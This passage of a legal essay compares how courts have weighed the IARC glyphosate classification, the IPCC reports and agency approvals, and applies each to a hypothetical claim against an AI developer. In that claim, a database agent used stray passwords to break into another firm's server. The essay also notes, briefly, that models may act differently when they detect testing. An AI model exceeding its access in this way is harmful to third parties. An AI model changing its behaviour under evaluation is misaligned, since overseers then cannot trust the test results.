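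He added that the article would have failed even if Zhang had done the analysis well, because it reported a "compelling link" but did not say that Roundup causes lymphoma. It was also five years old, and Zhang admitted that she would now use newer data. The order is worth reading for any lawyer who plans to file a published model evaluation without calling a witness to explain it.

### What the Hardeman jury heard

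Edwin Hardeman used Roundup from the 1980s until 2012 and learned in early 2015 that he had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. His case was the first of the federal cases to go to trial. Monsanto asked that the jury decide causation in a separate first phase, before hearing how the company had tried to influence regulators. Chhabria agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 61* (2019). The claimants objected that jurors would wonder how a product that had gone largely unregulated for decades could be dangerous. He considered this a minor concern, partly because the jury would probably hear something about IARC's classification.

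The jurors heard that IARC had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but they did not see its report. They also heard that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two European Union agencies had concluded otherwise. The judge excluded similar conclusions from other countries' regulators as repetitive. He then told the jurors not to defer to any of these bodies, whose conclusions were "not a substitute for your own independent assessment of the evidence" (Chhabria, 2019, *Pretrial Order No. 108*).

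The jury found that Roundup had been a substantial factor in causing Hardeman's cancer. After a second phase, it awarded him about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages, which Chhabria cut to $20 million. For the second phase, *Pretrial Order No. 114* (2019) excluded evidence of Monsanto's conduct regarding the IARC classification, under an earlier motion to keep out company conduct after Hardeman stopped using the product. He stopped in 2012, so the 2015 classification came too late to warn him.

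In *Hardeman v. Monsanto Company* (Nelson, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict. Monsanto argued that the classification proved very little because IARC had used no new data and had not measured the risk from actual use. Nelson, writing for the court, replied that this missed the point, because the trial judge had admitted the classification to offset the disadvantage that splitting the trial caused Hardeman. If the jurors had heard from every foreign regulator, they might have started counting agencies instead of assessing the science. Any error would have been harmless, given the judge's instruction and the expert testimony. The court also held that federal pesticide law did not displace Hardeman's claim, an issue the US Supreme Court later took up in *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

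The classification in *Hardeman* thus helped the claimant only a little. It weakened the inference that Roundup must be safe because regulators had approved it, but Hardeman's experts had to prove the causal link themselves.

The ruling on what Monsanto could have known is just as useful to claimants. Hardeman had to show that the link between Roundup and cancer was known or knowable by 2012, and Nelson held that he had done so without relying on IARC. The EPA had called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985 after a mouse study, although it reversed itself in 1991. Several studies in the 1990s reported an association with cancer. In the same decade Monsanto hired Dr Parry, a specialist in genetic damage, who found signs that glyphosate might harm genetic material and urged the company to run specific tests. Monsanto never ran all of them. The court relied on this failure again when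 it upheld the punitive damages, though it accepted that both sides had credible evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

### A warning label that rested on IARC's view

Two years later the Ninth Circuit considered whether a state could make companies print IARC's conclusion on their products. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of carcinogens. The law requires the list to include substances that IARC has identified as carcinogens, so the state agency that keeps it had to add glyphosate in 2017 without making its own scientific judgement. The agency had twice found that glyphosate in drinking water was unlikely to cause cancer. A coalition of farm groups and Monsanto sued, arguing that the warning violated their right to free speech.

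Under the First Amendment, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. To require any other disclosure, the state must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The standard Proposition 65 label describes a chemical as known to the state to cause cancer. The court found this misleading because "known" has a technical meaning in the statute that shoppers would not guess.

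During the appeal, California wrote a softer warning. In it, the state gave IARC's classification, added that the EPA had found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer and that other authorities had made similar determinations, and mentioned that exposure affects a person's "potential risk". Callahan, writing for herself and one other judge, rejected that version too. She reasoned that even if each sentence was true, the label as a whole still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe, and it made the science look evenly divided when IARC stood "essentially alone". She also objected to the word "risk", because IARC had found only a hazard and no agency had found a risk. She added that California could publicise its view on its own website or in an advertising campaign.

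Judge Schroeder dissented. In her view, the label consisted of five accurate sentences, and the majority had called it controversial because of the very disagreement it disclosed. She also thought a warning could not be controversial just because it conflicts with the seller's wish to sell, since every product warning does. She pointed out that in 2022 the same court had thrown out the EPA's finding on glyphosate and cancer for lack of substantial evidence, which made the agency a poor standard of comparison. She also noted that makers of hazardous products have paid for studies to create doubt where little existed. She would have sent the new label back to the trial judge.

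Schroeder had the stronger argument about accuracy, because the label did report both sides. The majority's point about "risk" is harder to answer, because a shopper will naturally read the word as a statement about her own chances of getting cancer. But the decision concerns compelled speech, not evidence. The same court could consistently let the *Hardeman* jury hear IARC's classification and stop California from requiring it on a bottle, because jurors also hear the other side's experts and a judge's instructions, while a shopper has only the label. If a state required AI developers to print UK AISI's conclusions on their products, the developers could raise the same objection wherever the conclusions were in serious dispute.

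### Criticisms of IARC's evidence and members

In a 2018 memorandum that Callahan summarises, the EPA complained that IARC had considered only some of the available studies and had included irrelevant ones, such as tests for genetic damage in worms, fish and reptiles. It also criticised the lack of outside peer review and public comment. Robert Tarone, a statistician and disputed witness in *Delmore-Barton v. Monsanto Company*, argued in a published critique that the working group had summarised the animal experiments incompletely.

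IARC has replied that it uses only public evidence, so that anyone can check its conclusions. This rule accounts for much of the difference between IARC and the EPA, because many of the animal studies on glyphosate come from manufacturers, who submitted them to regulators without publishing them in journals. The rule also excluded newer results from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link with lymphoma. The working group's chairman, Aaron Blair, was a researcher on that study and knew of the results, but his colleagues did not publish them until 2018, three years after the classification.

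Critics object that some participants in the IARC meeting, including Jameson and Portier, later testified for the claimants. Portier had attended as an invited specialist and later campaigned for stricter regulation of glyphosate, partly while the claimants' lawyers were paying him. IARC answers that participants must declare their interests, that invited specialists do not vote on the classification, and that companies may send observers, as Monsanto did. A judge might reasonably consider a working group less independent if its members can expect paid work as witnesses after they publish, though being hired later does not prove that a scientist was biased at the time. Chhabria left such matters to cross-examination, where Monsanto could question Portier about them.

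### AI capability tests as hazard findings

A capability test of an AI model resembles an IARC finding. Toxicologists give rodents far larger doses than people would encounter, to detect any capacity to cause cancer. UK AISI and CAISI did something similar when they told Kimi K3 to attack an undefended network. Such a test is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how often a company's database agent will break into a stranger's server.

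Chhabria's objections apply here with little change. A court would ask about the agent's access instead of the dose: which tools and permissions it had, whether it was online, and how many customers were running it. The haulage firm needs evidence that the agent tends to use stray passwords, not just that it can hack, as the claimants needed evidence about lymphoma and not just cancer in general. An expert for the firm who only read out the Kimi K3 results would be in Jameson's position. She would do better to follow Portier and Weisenburger by examining the underlying tests and explaining why they apply to this agent in ordinary use.

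Unlike IARC's classification of glyphosate, a model evaluation can cover the exact product in dispute. Hardeman had used Roundup, which contains glyphosate but also water and chemicals called surfactants. One Monsanto toxicologist wrote in an internal email that the company could not call Roundup non-carcinogenic, because it had not done the necessary tests on the finished product. If a government institute has tested the same version of the developer's agent, with the same tools and instructions, the developer does not have to show that findings about a component also hold for the whole product. If the institute tested only the model inside the agent, the developer has evidence about only one component.

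Unlike a doctor, an engineer can also repeat the event. At least 70% of non-Hodgkin's lymphomas have no known cause, and Hardeman had lived for decades with hepatitis C, which is a known cause. His experts could only rule out the alternatives and argue that Roundup was the most likely remaining cause. The haulage firm's expert could give a copy of the agent the same locked file a thousand times and count how often it searched for a password. If the test conditions were realistic, that count would provide an estimate of the risk, rather than only show that a hazard exists. It would also be much closer to proof of what happened in this case than anything IARC can offer.

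The expert would need the right version of the agent, though, and the developer may have altered or withdrawn it. The agent might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. AI results go out of date faster than cancer studies, so if Zhang's article was too old to rely on after five years, a capability score might be too old within a year.

The firm can still use a pure hazard finding to argue that the developer was careless. Chhabria accepted that a substance may justify preventive measures and further study well before the evidence would support a verdict on causation. Dr Parry's findings counted against Monsanto although they did not prove that Roundup causes cancer. Similarly, a report that agents sometimes use passwords they come across could support the firm's argument for a live-internet test.

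## Whether an assessment shows what experts agree on: climate reports in court

IARC's classification of glyphosate was the judgement of 17 scientists, and Monsanto could answer it by pointing to regulators who disagreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the broader task of reporting what the published research as a whole supports, how firmly, and where researchers still differ. Judges in several countries have relied on its reports, mostly in cases against governments. The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment, so the climate cases give some idea of how it could help the haulage firm.

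### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, but unpaid scientists write the reports, without doing new research for them. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

Governments first approve an outline. Some have used this stage to keep topics out, for example by opposing references to "fossil fuel", according to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among them. The chosen authors then draft on their own.

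Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally gave the experts eight weeks to comment. Review editors then check how the authors dealt with the comments. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) describes their job as making sure every substantive comment gets proper consideration and the text reflects genuine controversies. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and received over 78,000 comments.

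The authors state their certainty in two ways. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement. Where the authors can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term with a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
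| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's phrase "more likely than not" is also the civil standard of proof, so a judge can translate an IPCC finding into legal terms. Judge Chhabria could not do this with IARC's "probably". But the translation works only for the statement the scientists made. A "very likely" finding about heatwaves across a continent does not make it very likely that climate change caused one claimant's illness.

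The scale also leaves a dated record of what scientists knew, which is very useful to a court that must judge an old decision by the knowledge of its time, as in *Roe*. In 2001 the IPCC thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. By 2007 it thought this very likely, and in 2013 it called human influence extremely likely to be the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal.

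At the last stage, government delegates meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects to the wording. The authors can refuse changes that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept each of those long chapters as a whole, without agreeing on individual sentences. The procedures in IPCC (2013) list this "acceptance" as a separate step from the line-by-line "approval" of the summary.

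Politics plainly affects the summary. Another scholarly chapter, *Politics of Approval*, says political struggle within the IPCC is most visible in the approval session. But oil-exporting states take part in that struggle too, so an approved sentence is unlikely to be alarmist and may well be weaker than its authors would have liked.

A state that disputes an approved sentence in court has to explain why its own delegates agreed to it. A government may change its mind, since approval is not a treaty promise, but the judge would want to know what had changed. The state would also need experts willing to contradict a review that its officials had several chances to comment on. States usually accept the science and argue about its legal consequences.

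### A film measured against the consensus

In 2007 the British government sent *An Inconvenient Truth*, a climate film by the former US vice-president Al Gore, to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. The Education Act 1996 requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views and to present political issues in a balanced way. The government admitted that the film was political. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, Mr Justice Burton (2007) had to decide whether sending it to schools amounted to promoting its political views. That depended partly on whether the guidance for teachers dealt with the film's mistakes.

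Dimmock's barrister accepted, for the purposes of the hearing, that the IPCC's 2007 assessment represented the scientific consensus, so Burton had a standard for identifying mistakes that both parties accepted. He emphasised that he was not analysing the scientific questions himself. He picked nine complaints from a long list and tested them against the IPCC report and the evidence of the government's expert, Peter Stott. He left aside the evidence of Dimmock's expert, whose views Stott thought were partly inconsistent with the IPCC's.

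Some of the comparisons were easy. Gore showed cities flooded by a sea-level rise of about seven metres, as though this might happen soon, while the consensus was that it would take millennia. He suggested that the ocean current that warms western Europe might shut down. The IPCC considered a shutdown very unlikely, although it thought the current was likely to slow. Two of the nine points were simpler questions of fact. Burton found no evidence for Gore's claim that Pacific islanders had evacuated to New Zealand, and the only study either side could find on drowned polar bears was about four bears that had died because of a storm.

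The government rewrote its guidance during the case to address all nine points. Burton held that schools could show the film with the new guidance, but that the government would have broken the law without it. He also held that balance does not require equal time for a small minority of dissenting scientists.

Because Dimmock conceded the authority of the IPCC, the case does not establish that a court must accept the IPCC's findings, but it does show a practical way to use an assessment. The haulage firm could compare the developer's sales brochure with the International AI Safety Report in the same way if the developer agreed that the report represents the field, though a well-advised developer would probably not agree.

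### What states owe their citizens

The Dutch courts went further and used the science to quantify a legal duty. Urgenda, an environmental group, sued the Netherlands for cutting emissions too slowly. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. According to the Hague Court of Appeal's summary in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that the rights to life and to private and family life oblige a state to do its part against dangerous climate change. To decide the size of that part, the Supreme Court relied on a consensus among climate scientists and the international community that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020. A cut of at least 25% also fitted the targets the state itself thought necessary for later years.

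The range came from one of the 2007 assessment's long chapters, which governments had accepted without approving each line. Much of its legal force came later, when governments referred to it in decisions at UN climate conferences. The range applied to industrialised countries as a group, so the state argued that it did not bind the Netherlands individually. The Supreme Court thought the state should have justified doing less than the group's minimum, but it had not.

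In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights used IPCC reports mainly to establish facts. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about warming, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court accepted that human-caused climate change exists, that it seriously threatens human rights, and that states know this and can act. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened had questioned the IPCC's findings. The judges said they trusted the reports because of how the authors choose literature, the review and approval process, and the arrangements for correcting errors.

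In the Hague judges' summary of the legal result, states have little discretion over whether to commit to fighting climate change, partly because they agree on the overall targets, but wide discretion over the means. Switzerland lost because of gaps in its legislation, including its failure to quantify its national emissions limits. The court did not calculate a percentage for it. Four women had also complained individually, but their complaints failed because they could not show that climate change affected them personally enough.

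The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on states' climate obligations on 23 July 2025. Its judges had met IPCC authors before the hearings, and the opinion records that the participants agreed IPCC reports are the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. The judges used the science to interpret what states had promised. For example, they treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal because states had moved towards that figure in later decisions based on the science. A state that wants compensation must still prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between a particular breach and a particular harm. The opinion is not binding, but governments have had to respond to it. The Dutch government's *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering* (2026), sent to parliament in November,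 sets out what the opinion means for the Kingdom of the Netherlands.

### Agreed science without liability

In *Pabai v Commonwealth* (2025), two elders from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait sued Australia in negligence. Justice Wigney accepted that climate change was already damaging their islands and found that the emissions targets Australia set in 2015, 2020 and 2021 did not match the best available science. The elders still lost, because Wigney held that setting a national target is a matter of core government policy, for which the state owes no duty of care. They also could not prove that higher Australian targets would have made a measurable difference to the damage, and the law gave no compensation for the loss of their culture.

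Wigney's first two reasons would not help an AI developer much. A company that releases a database agent is not making national policy, and the haulage firm can trace its loss to one agent on one server. The case still shows how much a claimant has left to prove after a court has accepted everything in an assessment.

The claim against Shell is closer to the haulage case, because the defendant was a company and the claimants relied on a standard of care. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, including those from customers burning its fuels, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, relied on an unwritten duty in Dutch tort law, which judges interpret using objective sources such as legislation, fundamental rights, case law and expert reports.

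The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, by the law firm Stibbe, explains that the court agreed Shell must reduce its emissions. But the 45% figure was a global average. Some sectors and companies have to cut more and others less, so the scientific consensus did not include a figure for oil and gas, according to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024). Burges Salmon, another law firm, quotes the judges as concluding that the available figures gave them too little support "to oblige Shell to reduce its CO2 emissions by a certain percentage". They also thought an order about customers' emissions would achieve nothing if competitors sold the same fuel instead.

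A group figure was therefore enough against the Netherlands but not against Shell. I think this was more because of what the defendants had done with the science than because of the science itself.

The Dutch state had endorsed the range at successive conferences and had set itself similar goals, but nobody had agreed how to divide a global cut among companies.

Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court has not yet ruled. At the hearing on 22 May 2026, Milieudefensie (2026) argued that a specific percentage has a solid legal basis. Shell points out that the Supreme Court reviews whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, so it is unlikely to reassess the science. The judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). Even if the appeal fails, claimants could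 try again with better evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright reads the 2024 judgment as leaving room for a specific target once there is enough scientific consensus on one.

The Hague judges also declined to apply the *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch") factors, the usual Dutch test for dangerous situations, because they thought worldwide climate change was not quite the same kind of danger. The test is named after a 1965 case in which a drinks deliveryman left a hatch open in a café and a customer fell through it. A court considers how likely people were to be careless, how likely and how serious an accident was, and how much trouble a precaution would have been. An AI agent with passwords within reach and a live internet connection is much more like the open hatch. A claimant in such a case needs evidence about one danger and one precaution, and does not have to work out the defendant's share of a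 global total.

A claim can also fail because of evidence about a specific danger. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, wanted the German energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake. The appeal court in Hamm accepted that such a company can be liable in proportion to its contribution, according to *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on climate cases against companies. But he lost in 2025 because the estimated risk of a flood reaching his house was only about 1%. The article notes criticism that the estimate ignored cumulative climate effects. An IPCC report could not have settled this dispute over the risk that one lake posed to one house.

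### An agency that relied on assessments

American judges have considered the IPCC's reports when reviewing regulation. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, a finding it has since repealed. Companies and states that challenged the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012) argued that the agency had handed its judgement to the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It said the agency had reviewed the existing evidence and reached its own conclusion, and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question.

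The challengers also found mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, including an unfounded prediction about Himalayan glaciers and an inflated figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The court did not think these isolated errors undermined the agency's finding, given that the assessment drew on about 18,000 peer-reviewed studies. A court would probably respond similarly to a developer who found two wrong numbers in the International AI Safety Report, unless the claimant relied on one of them.

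The court was reviewing an agency's decision, so it asked only whether the agency had enough evidence to decide as it did. The haulage firm would not get the same leeway, because it has to prove its own case.

### The dispute over the judges' climate chapter

The climate chapter that the Federal Judicial Center withdrew from its *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* in February 2026 involved far fewer people than an IPCC summary. Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote it. Both are affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. The chapter generally reflected the IPCC's conclusions and acknowledged uncertainty, according to a news report reposted as *FJC – Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence Censored*. The contents list of the manual's *Reference Guide on Climate Science* includes corporate contributions to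 climate change and the use of the science to prove causation and harm, both subjects in which oil companies facing lawsuits had an interest.

Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) reports that the 27 Republican state attorneys general complained in their letter of 29 January that the authors had apparently consulted nobody who disagreed with their idea of "consensus", and had not cited the experts behind a recent Department of Energy report. That report was a poor example, because scientists had criticised it extensively and a federal judge ruled the same month that the department had broken the law in issuing it. David Faigman, a law dean, told Eos that anyone writing a chapter on the measles vaccine would have no obligation to include opponents of vaccination.

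The center's director replied on 6 February in a single sentence that the center "has omitted" the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government. *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”* (Wentz and Horton, 2026) reports that 22 of the attorneys general had by then also urged Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut its funding. Attorneys general of 21 states (2026) then asked the National Academies to remove the chapter as well.

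The Academies refused at first. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, pointed out that an oversight committee and a separate group of anonymous reviewers, both of which included judges and scientists, had examined the draft. The Academies changed course in August after President Trump threatened their funding, as Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the authors and editors had produced the chapter, and said it was "not about the validity of climate science".

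Pielke (2026) makes a more serious complaint about the authorship in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, alleging that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather events came from a 2020 law review article whose lead author was Michael Burger. Burger directs the Sabin Center and also has a position at the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published an interim staff report on the chapter in September and scheduled a hearing titled *A Climate of Bias* (2026) for 19 November.

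If Pielke is right, the text that judges received as neutral background came partly from a lawyer with ties to one side. That would justify commissioning a new chapter, although it would not make the science in the old one wrong. It would not justify withdrawing the chapter without giving a reason, and the center withdrew it before Pielke published his allegation. The same edition of the manual introduced a chapter on artificial intelligence, so AI companies and the people suing them now know that the center can withdraw a chapter within about a week of a complaint.

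### How the International AI Safety Report compares

The International AI Safety Report shares the IPCC's basic method but lacks several of the features that made the IPCC persuasive in court:

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Founded in 1988; six full assessments | Agreed in 2023; two full editions |
| Review | Two rounds open to outside experts, with review editors | Specialists, an advisory panel, senior advisers, civil society and industry |
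| Government role | Approves the summary line by line | Nominates advisers; approves no wording |
| Certainty | Defined terms, some with probabilities | Mostly ordinary words, such as "plausible" |
| Agreement | Part of the confidence rating | Described in prose |

The age of the field matters more than the age of the institution. Physicists established in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and a range that the IPCC published in 2007 could still support a judgment in 2019. A twelve-year-old estimate of what AI agents can do would be only of historical interest. Bengio and colleagues publish far more often than the IPCC, which suits the subject but gives other researchers less time to test a finding before the next edition replaces it.

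The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's reports differ less in how they are reviewed than it seems. More than 100 experts contributed to the AI report's 2026 edition, and in both cases the writers decide what to do with most comments. But Bengio's team lists no review editors, whose job at the IPCC is to make sure the writers take objections seriously. A lawyer cross-examining an expert on the AI report could fairly ask who did that job.

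No government approved the wording of the AI report, so a government could dispute any sentence in it without contradicting itself. Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that global risk management frameworks "are still immature" and that there are significant gaps in the evidence. A developer could quote this in its defence. However, a foreword supports the project as a whole and does not commit the minister's government to any particular finding. The writers' independence also has an advantage, because no state could make them remove a phrase it disliked.

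Because the AI report has no fixed scale of likelihood, a court cannot trace how certainty grew from one edition to the next, as it can with the IPCC's statements on warming. It can still find a fair amount of agreement in the report. Bengio and colleagues state without much qualification that AI systems have improved at mathematics, coding and working autonomously, and that they remain "jagged", doing some hard tasks well and failing at some easy ones. Experts are far apart on other matters. The 2025 edition recorded that some considered a loss of human control over AI implausible, while others thought it likely.

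Under Cheng's consensus rule, a judge in the haulage case might accept that experts agree models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. She would find no comparable agreement on how often an agent will use a stray password. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly.

Most defendants in the leading climate cases were governments, while most AI defendants will be companies. Companies don't vote on IPCC summaries, but oil companies have often accepted the science. In 2018 Chevron's lawyer told a federal judge in San Francisco that the company accepted the IPCC's consensus, and Shell agrees with Milieudefensie that urgent action is necessary. These companies instead dispute their own responsibility. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court was considering whether communities in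 Colorado could sue ExxonMobil and Suncor for climate damage under state law (Donovan, *Big Oil on Trial*, 2026). In France, however, a court has ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026).

An AI developer has less reason to concede the science, because the AI report has a shorter record. But the industry reviewers for the 2026 edition included OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies on either side of the July attack. A company that reviewed the draft would find it hard to deny having known about the warning on safety testing, but commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it. A claimant would find better evidence of agreement in the developer's own safety framework. The Dutch state's own targets counted against it in *Urgenda*, and a company that has published a list of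 the dangers it will test for has made a similar commitment.

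## When agency findings bind a court, persuade it or carry no weight

If a statute gives legal force to an agency's conclusion about a product, that conclusion can end a lawsuit without anyone in court testing the science behind it. The latest example is *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, which the US Supreme Court decided 7–2 on 25 June 2026.

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. Monsanto argued that the verdict could not stand because federal law preempted, or displaced, the state law behind it. The Missouri courts rejected that argument, as most other courts had in similar cases, including the Ninth Circuit in *Hardeman*.

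### How a label became law

The federal pesticide statute requires the EPA to approve a pesticide's label before anyone sells the product. The agency must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health and nothing false or misleading. The manufacturer must then use that label, and risks civil and criminal penalties if it changes a safety warning without permission. Under the heading "Uniformity", the statute also forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

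Justice Kavanaugh based the majority opinion on these provisions. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup with that label. Both sides accepted that a duty to warn under state negligence or product law counts as a state labelling requirement. Durnell's verdict required a warning that the EPA did not, so the statute displaced the verdict.

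Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. The statute bans the sale of "misbranded" pesticides, which include any whose label lacks a necessary warning. In her view Missouri law imposed exactly the same requirement. Under the statute, registration is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance (evidence that suffices unless someone rebuts it) and is no defence to an offence. As an example, she cited a Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999 without any warning that the container could leak. The agency soon decided that the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

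Kavanaugh replied that the clause about registration concerns the EPA's own enforcement, not private lawsuits, and that it would be unfair to make a company pay for using the label the government required. He also called it highly doubtful that the EPA would penalise a manufacturer for using an approved label. The majority does not discuss the leaking container, which counts against that last point. But the dissent also has a weakness, because the uniformity clause would have very little effect if every jury could decide for itself which warnings are necessary.

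The EPA's view prevailed because Congress had given its labelling decision the force of law. A less careful decision would have had the same force until someone got it changed. Neither opinion depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the justices did not weigh the EPA's studies against IARC's or find that Durnell's experts were wrong. The majority notes that the EPA had repeatedly found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer and that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed. It mentions only in a citation that in 2022 a federal court threw out the agency's most recent decision on glyphosate.

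In *Durnell*, the statute removed the claim to which the evidence about cancer was relevant, but the EPA's conclusion about cancer did not bind anyone. The case therefore does not quite fit the strongest treatment a court can give a finding, which is to disregard contrary evidence on the point. In a lawsuit that does not depend on the label, a claimant's experts could still testify that glyphosate causes lymphoma, and Monsanto's experts could still cite the EPA.

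### Approvals that leave a claim alone

Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies in other regulated industries to cite the decision, since several statutes on food and consumer products contain nearly identical clauses. The law professor Michael Herz reads the decision more narrowly in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*. He points out that the case depended on one provision of one statute, and that the majority did not say states lose their power over a product whenever a federal agency considers it safe. The two readings are compatible, because the companies Hjelmaas has in mind also have a statute to rely on.

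Earlier Supreme Court cases show how much depends on the kind of approval:

| Case | What the agency had done | State-law claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Cleared a pacemaker part as equivalent to one already on sale | Survived |
| *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) | Registered a pesticide without reviewing whether it worked | Could survive if it matched the federal standard |
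| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Reviewed and approved a heart catheter in detail | Preempted |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Approved a drug label that the maker could strengthen by itself | Survived |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Approved a label that the maker had to use | Preempted |

In *Wyeth*, a musician lost her arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, but the approval counted only as evidence for the company, because Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs and the company could have added a stronger warning without waiting for permission.

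*Bates* is the most useful of these cases for AI. Farmers complained that a weedkiller had stunted their crops. The majority in *Durnell* says the decision depended on the EPA not having reviewed whether the product worked, though Jackson denies this. On the majority's reading, an approval displaces only claims about matters the agency examined. Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence for AI models, and the licensing body checked only whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The licence would be a poor defence against the haulage firm, because the licensing body would not have examined what the agent does when it encounters a locked file.

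### Compliance as evidence of care

Where no statute displaces the claim, American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute or regulation as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may find insufficient. In many states, however, breaking a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened is negligence in itself unless the defendant has an excuse. The difference makes sense if regulations set a minimum, because a defendant can meet the minimum and still be careless. Hand similarly thought that a whole trade could fall short of reasonable care.

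English law is similar, but a court may go further when officials have deliberately fixed the relevant limit. In *Budden v BP Oil* (1980), two children claimed that lead from petrol had harmed them. The oil companies had kept within the maximum lead content that ministers had set by regulation and Parliament had approved. The Court of Appeal held that the companies were not negligent. It reasoned that a judge who found otherwise would in effect replace a national limit with her own, in a case between private parties and without hearing from everyone the limit affected.

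The haulage firm's developer has no equivalent of the lead limit. It may have followed NIST's draft on benchmark testing, or let CAISI test the underlying model, and either would be some evidence of a responsible attitude. But NIST describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and no official has said that following them is enough.

### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide such questions of law for themselves, though they may still consider the agency's interpretation and give it whatever weight its reasoning deserves.

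In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that the statute governing judicial review still requires judges to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Agencies can still lose under that standard, as the EPA did over glyphosate in 2022. The decision also leaves Congress free to give an agency the power to make binding determinations. Durnell cited *Loper Bright* to argue that the EPA's labelling system exceeded the agency's authority. The majority rejected this argument in a single paragraph, because the pesticide statute expressly requires the agency to make regulations and to determine whether each label complies.

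Justice Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately that the Constitution makes "Laws" supreme over state law, and that an agency's decision may not be a law. If more justices shared this view, Congress would find it harder to let any agency, including a future AI regulator, displace state negligence claims by approving a product.

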